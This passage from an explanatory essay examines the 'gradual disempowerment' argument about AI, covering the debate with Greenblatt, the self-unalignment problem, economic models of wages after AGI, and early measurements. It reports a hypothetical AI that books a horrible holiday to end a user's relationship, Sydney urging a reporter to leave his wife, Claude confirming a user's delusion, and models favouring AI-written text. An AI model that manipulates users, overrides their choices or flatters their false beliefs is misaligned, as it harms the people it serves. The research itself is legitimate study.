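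The strength of Greenblatt's argument about advice depends on whether the half who listen can make the other half comply. Within one country they often can, since a majority can pass a law and the police will enforce it on everyone. No such police exist between countries, so the argument is more convincing for a problem that one government can fix than for military or economic competition between great powers.

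### A principal whose wishes conflict

These arguments all assume that a principal wants something definite. Kulveit and Rose Hadshar questioned this in *The self-unalignment problem* (2023). A principal is self-unaligned when its own wishes conflict, so "do what it wants" could mean several things.

Their toy model describes a principal, H, as a set of parts, p₁ to pₙ, that want different things. The parts share one picture of the world, and an aggregation mechanism, Σ, turns their wishes into actions. H could be a person torn between work and family, or a country whose citizens vote. "What H wants" could then mean:

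- whatever comes out of Σ, such as the result of the vote;
- what the separate parts want;
- what would come out of a better mechanism, one that left no way to satisfy one part more without satisfying another less.

An AI can go wrong under any of these readings. Suppose you ask your assistant to make you more productive. If it serves the output of Σ, it takes the request as given and may find that the easiest method is to make you care less about your friends, your family and art. If it serves the parts, it may override a decision you have made. In another of Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, you ask for a nice holiday destination for you and your partner. The AI concludes that on longer reflection you would want to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up. Even with a better mechanism, somebody would usually have to choose among many compromises in which no part can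 gain without another losing.

Kulveit and Hadshar also applied the idea to Bing's Sydney personality, which declared its love for a newspaper reporter and urged him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably didn't want to leave her, but he did want a shocking story, and Sydney gave him one. They used the example to argue that almost any behaviour can pass for aligned if nobody has said how the AI should treat conflicting wishes. They did not claim that Sydney was well aligned.

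This weakens the inference that if someone with a loyal AI ended up badly, the AI can't have been aligned. That inference makes Greenblatt's view attractive, and it would hold for a person with one consistent set of wishes. But when the principal is divided, an AI can satisfy the strongest wish at each step and still produce an outcome that most of the principal's parts would have rejected. The principal may also change along the way. In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, Kulveit's group warned that an apparently aligned AI might have a reason to make its principal more consistent, since a consistent principal is easier to satisfy.

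The inference holds under a stricter definition, on which an AI is aligned only if its principal would approve of the whole path after careful reflection. Christiano's idea of "preferences on reflection" suggests this kind of definition. Kulveit recalls discussing this with Christiano years ago and thinking it was a real source of disagreement between them. Kulveit's intuition is that letting AI extend a bundle of conflicting values step by step can lead almost anywhere.

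The stricter definition also creates a problem for Greenblatt, whose objection assumes that developers have solved alignment with little effort. Getting an AI to follow instructions may be easy, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Getting it to find the path that a divided person would endorse comes much closer to guaranteeing one, but nobody knows how to write that as a training objective. Greenblatt's advisers fall between these two, because they would point out when a person might think differently on reflection, unless the person had asked not to hear it.

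A commenter on *The self-unalignment problem* suggested avoiding the question by having AI do what people say and cause no damage. Others replied that people also disagree about what counts as damage, such as whether copying a mind into a computer and discarding the body is death.

### Leaving the problem to later AI

Greenblatt thought that research into agency and into aligning a whole civilisation was relatively hard, and that aligned AI advisers could do it when people needed it. Kulveit often hears a blunter version from alignment researchers, who say that future aligned AIs will solve the problem, or else everyone is doomed anyway. He says he is tempted to reply that humans would then stay in control by doing exactly what the AIs told them. He calls that reply a strawman, and allows that gradual disempowerment might be one more problem that better thinking can solve.

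Kulveit argues that if progress is gradual, institutions will already be full of weaker AIs by the time anyone builds a superhuman one. Those AIs will have reduced the institutions' need for people and changed what the institutions reward. The same institutions will then decide what the stronger AI is for. He thinks that anyone who expects that AI to be aligned with them personally is assuming that individuals have somehow gained a great deal of the power that companies and states hold today.

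Duvenaud made a similar point when speaking to 80,000 Hours. If everyone received a greatly improved AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity, he would expect a very good outcome. But he thinks it is more likely that stronger AI will spread gradually, reaching people roughly in order of how much power they already have, and that most people will use it for their own ends.

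This answer shows that weaker AIs will influence the institutions, but not that the influence will be bad. The same systems could help journalists find corruption or help voters understand a budget. The answer also matters less if progress is very fast, as Greenblatt suspects it may be, because institutions would have less time to change before the strongest systems arrived. People would also have less time to notice what was happening. Delegation has a practical weakness too. A commenter on Greenblatt's post who liked most of his proposals doubted that AIs trained to improve measurable scores would do real work on questions about society, for which nobody has a good score.

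### Where the two sides differ

Greenblatt and the paper's authors agree that people need aligned AI, and that a few humans could use obedient AI to take power from the rest. They disagree, or at least place their bets differently, on five questions:

- **Ownership:** will ordinary people have AIs that are loyal to them and roughly as capable as those of companies and states?
- **Timing:** will such AIs arrive while people still have votes, wages and savings to protect?
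- **Coordination:** will AI reduce the cost of making and enforcing agreements faster than it increases the pressure to compete?
- **Meaning:** does "aligned" mean following a person's instructions, or reaching an outcome that the person would endorse on reflection?
- **Scope:** if a small group of humans keeps control and everyone else loses it, has humanity been disempowered?

The questions about scope and meaning are partly matters of definition. Evidence could settle the other three, though much of it would become available only after people had started to depend on the answer.

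## What research the argument calls for

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start gathering that evidence before people come to depend on AI. They mostly ask for groundwork because, as they write in "Gradual Disempowerment", nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

*Gradual Disempowerment* first proposes measuring human influence. Economists could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, or count how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Researchers could also track how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and check whether laws are still simple enough for people to understand. The paper also calls for limits on AI influence, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on what AIs may own. Finally, it calls for stronger human institutions, including faster democratic processes and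 AI delegates that represent ordinary people, which is close to what Greenblatt proposes.

The limits face the competitive pressure that the paper itself describes, since a country that insists on human oversight will move more slowly than rivals that don't. Measurement is easier to start, but it needs a baseline. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper's proposals depend on knowing how well institutions serve people today, and that a society whose judgement has already declined may not recognise the problem. This is a real difficulty, though a trend can be informative even when the starting level is uncertain.

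The most ambitious item is ecosystem alignment, which means aligning a whole system of people, institutions and AIs rather than a single AI. Someone aligning a single AI can ask the person it serves what they want and change how the AI is trained. Nobody trains an economy, and the people it should serve disagree with one another and change under its influence. Researchers would first have to define success, which would probably require something like the theory of superagents that Kulveit doesn't yet have. A modest start might be to simulate a market of people and AI agents, vary the ownership rules, and see under which rules human spending still determines what the market produces.

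### What economic models assume

Kulveit's February 2026 essay on economics after AGI shows more clearly what he wants from social scientists. He describes an economic model as reducing the world to roughly ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, but choosing what to keep is hard, and he thinks economists keep assumptions that powerful AI could break.

Standard economic models assume that only humans consume, because firms' profits go to people who spend them. If AIs own capital and have goals of their own, their spending is consumption too, and an economy could grow by serving them. The models also assume that people's preferences are fairly stable. Kulveit compares people living with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old living with her parents, who can change what she wants by manipulating her or just by pointing out consequences. The law protects children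 partly for this reason, and he suspects that adults may need similar protection. A third assumption is that property is secure, though ownership is often just a database record that a state has to enforce.

Kulveit accepts narrow models with clearly marked limits, but he objects when later blog posts and summaries leave those limits out. If a forecast depends on ten independent assumptions, each 60% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With five such assumptions, the chance is about 8%.

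The result depends heavily on the assumptions being independent. If they tend to hold or fail together, the joint chance could be close to 60%, and if they tend to exclude one another, it could be below 0.6%. A false assumption also doesn't always reverse the conclusion. The same calculation applies to Kulveit's side. If "Gradual Disempowerment" rests on four independent premises, each 60% likely, the chance that all four are right would be 13%. The calculation is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but weak evidence against any particular forecast.

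His second case is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a person writes one page of advertising copy an hour and an AI writes 100. If there is only one such AI, and an hour of its time is worth £1,000 in medical research, each page of copy takes time worth £10, so it makes sense to pay a person up to £10 an hour to write the copy instead.

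If anyone can start another instance of the AI for 10p an hour, a page costs a tenth of a penny, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the page they write in an hour. Comparative advantage still holds, because the person should still write copy, but their wage has fallen by a factor of 10,000, a drop on the scale Kulveit says the theory allows. At that wage, small frictions, such as waiting for a slow human, could make the work worth nothing to an employer.

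### An economist's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion from a model built with standard methods. He assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the available computing power will keep growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not. In the model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. People can keep some of the supplementary work, but only because replacing them isn't worth the computing power.

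A person's wage then cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, as in the advertising example. Since computing power grows and the number of people does not, labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and a possible 10⁵⁴ for all future computers. On those numbers, eight billion people would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

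But Restrepo also proves that total wages don't fall below their pre-AGI level if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If some of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce at least what they used to earn. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add at least that much where they are.

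This qualifies the advertising example. If AI makes everything as cheaply as it makes advertising copy, a wage of a tenth of a penny an hour would buy a good deal. Wages can fall below subsistence across the board only if people need something that AI doesn't make cheap, such as food grown on scarce land, or if frictions shut them out of work. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to bid for them against the AI economy. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. That rise might not help people who own no land, since they collect no rent. The proof also covers only total wages, so particular groups of workers could lose badly.

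Kulveit's questions expose another gap in Restrepo's model, which treats ownership as secure and has no AIs that own or want anything. Yet Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include policing, national security and decision-making, so in his model computers end up doing most of the work that protects property. Restrepo recognises that distribution becomes a central problem, and he suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource. He concludes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". Kulveit thinks the political trouble starts when the economy no longer needs people's work.

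Restrepo wrote before Kulveit's essay appeared. An economist who did reply to the essay largely agreed, and said that publishing on transformative AI is a nightmare because journals penalize unfamiliar assumptions so heavily. Another reader was sympathetic but wanted an example of a model whose conclusion fails once AIs can consume or change what people want. To this reader, forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share seemed to hold in both cases. Kulveit pointed to Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, and guessed that their central assumptions had about a one in a thousand and a one in a hundred chance of holding, respectively. The reader's request was fair, since Restrepo's result on the labour share, for example, doesn't depend on who consumes. Restrepo's reassurance about wages is more open to Kulveit's criticism,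 because workers can't retreat to a zone without AI if nobody protects their right to it.

### What researchers have measured

The first measurements cover small parts of the argument. Kulveit helped to run one of them, *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI models prefer things that an AI has described. The researchers took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human version and an AI version, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also chose, without knowing who had written what.

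| Author of the AI text | Item | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues compared the models' choices with people's to check whether the AI text was simply better. If it were, people should have preferred it as often as the models did, but they did so only for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The researchers worry that people will have to pay for AI writing help to get past AI gatekeepers, and that AI-run firms might eventually trade mostly with one another.

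Only six people judged each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. The models are now several generations old. Many of them also tended to pick whichever text came first, as GPT-4 did 73% of the time when it judged films. Showing every pair in both orders keeps this tendency from favouring either author, but it pulls the results towards 50% and may hide part of the preference. The experiment also didn't involve real sellers losing real income.

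Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing in particular. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it could easily be zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point effect but could have missed a three-point one. The main result held, and the models seem to share a general preference for AI prose. Switching to another company's model therefore won't remove the bias, but the bias is easier to avoid because writing with one model's help should work on all of them.

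*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest for the risk that the user would form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement, or let the AI take a personal decision. In a validation test, over 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

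Severe risk of false beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were rarer. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted or acted on a false belief. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and the researchers recorded phrases such as "it wasn't me".

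At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The study has no comparison group, though, and friends, newspapers and horoscopes also confirm false beliefs, so nobody knows how often these users would have held them anyway. Sharma and colleagues also say they measured what happens to one person in one conversation. The 2025 paper is about people losing their place in whole institutions, and someone could lose all economic and political influence even while getting excellent advice from Claude every day.

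In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe risk a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train their models on such ratings, they may reward the behaviour that creates the risk. The ratings also support Byrnes's doubt that people will choose an adviser who tells them what they don't want to hear.

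The figure that looks most like the paper's forecast comes from the US national accounts. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, a smaller share than around 1970. This measure leaves out the self-employed, while the usual labour share includes an estimate of what they earn by working. The gap between it and the 60% labour share that Kulveit and colleagues call stable is therefore not evidence that labour has lost ten points.

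The direction of the change fits the argument. But employees' share was falling long before chatbots existed, and the figure doesn't separate AI from other causes, such as high profits. A smaller share of a growing economy can also be a larger amount of money. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. That could be the first step towards replacing them, or a new kind of job in which employers still need them. None of these results measures human influence over a societal system, which the paper's authors most want to understand.

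### Whether to work on it

Kulveit has complained that intelligent people "flinch" from the subject. In an essay from early 2025, he described researchers who nod along to the claim that AI will make people economically unimportant, then change the subject to whether machines will ever give massages, or to a scenario they already know. He also blamed incentives. The AI laboratories grew out of worries about technical risk, and he thinks they have little to gain from asking where AI development leads if everything works. Funders find it hard to place a project that crosses several disciplines. He guessed that fewer than ten economists took the question seriously. He called all this subjective and admitted that he didn't know what was really going on.

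Yudkowsky makes the opposite charge, that people drift towards easier problems. Either charge could be true of some researchers, but neither shows which problem matters more.

Readers of the essay offered more ordinary explanations for why people ignore Kulveit's argument. One had stopped after the summary, expecting AI to advance faster and power to be more concentrated than the scenario requires, and told Kulveit that most people who ignore him think he is wrong. Another knew the authors, spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still didn't find it easy. This reader thought people quickly dismiss new grand theories about AI because most such theories are bad. Kulveit answered that the introduction takes ten minutes to read. A third reader found the threat vague and other threats more "shovel-ready", and asked for a detailed account of what a state might look like in five years. This seems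 the most useful criticism, because critics could check a detailed account. Even agreement may not help much, since one supporter admitted to praising many such ideas and then doing nothing about them for lack of time.

A commenter also doubted that the research would matter if somebody did it. He or she claimed that academic economics, sociology and political science have almost no effect on governments' AI policies, and suggested that Milton Friedman may have been the last economist to change the course of policy. That is too strong, because economists designed the auctions that governments use to sell radio spectrum, and academic work helped persuade central banks to adopt inflation targets. But those changes took years, which is a problem if AI moves faster.

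The topic gets more attention than it did when Kulveit complained. Some of the paper's authors held a workshop on civilisation after AGI in Vancouver in July 2025, and another followed in San Diego that December. Restrepo wrote his model for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, and Anthropic staff led the study of Claude conversations, so neither economists nor laboratories avoid the area entirely. Follow-up essays such as *human empowerment in an ai society* start from the paper. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026) brought the subject to a national audience in October 2026, and Landymore (2026) covered it the next day in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*.

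Press coverage doesn't add researchers, and CBS News wrote its headline for readers who had never heard of the idea. The estimate of five to ten full-time people for this cluster of work may now be too low, but even several times as many would be few compared with the staff working on technical alignment. The field is still neglected, although that alone doesn't make it a good one to work in.

Some parts of this research agenda are much more tractable than others. A researcher could repeat the AI–AI bias experiment with current models and a few hundred human judges, and Żatuchin has already worked out how to look for self-preference. Eight models with 200 trials per pairing would detect a five-point effect about as reliably as five models with 3,000. Someone with access to user data could follow the same people for months and compare them with people who don't use AI. An economist could take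 Restrepo's model, let AIs own some of the computing power or let property protection weaken, and see which results still hold. Ecosystem alignment has no comparable first project that everyone would recognise as progress.

The case for moving into this research is fairly strong for an economist, political scientist or evaluation designer, because useful projects exist and few people are doing them. It is weaker for a specialist in the inner workings of AI models, who would stop using scarce skills to become a beginner in social science. Such a specialist could accept all of Kulveit's argument and still stay in their field, since every remedy that relies on AI delegates or advisers needs those AIs to do what people ask.
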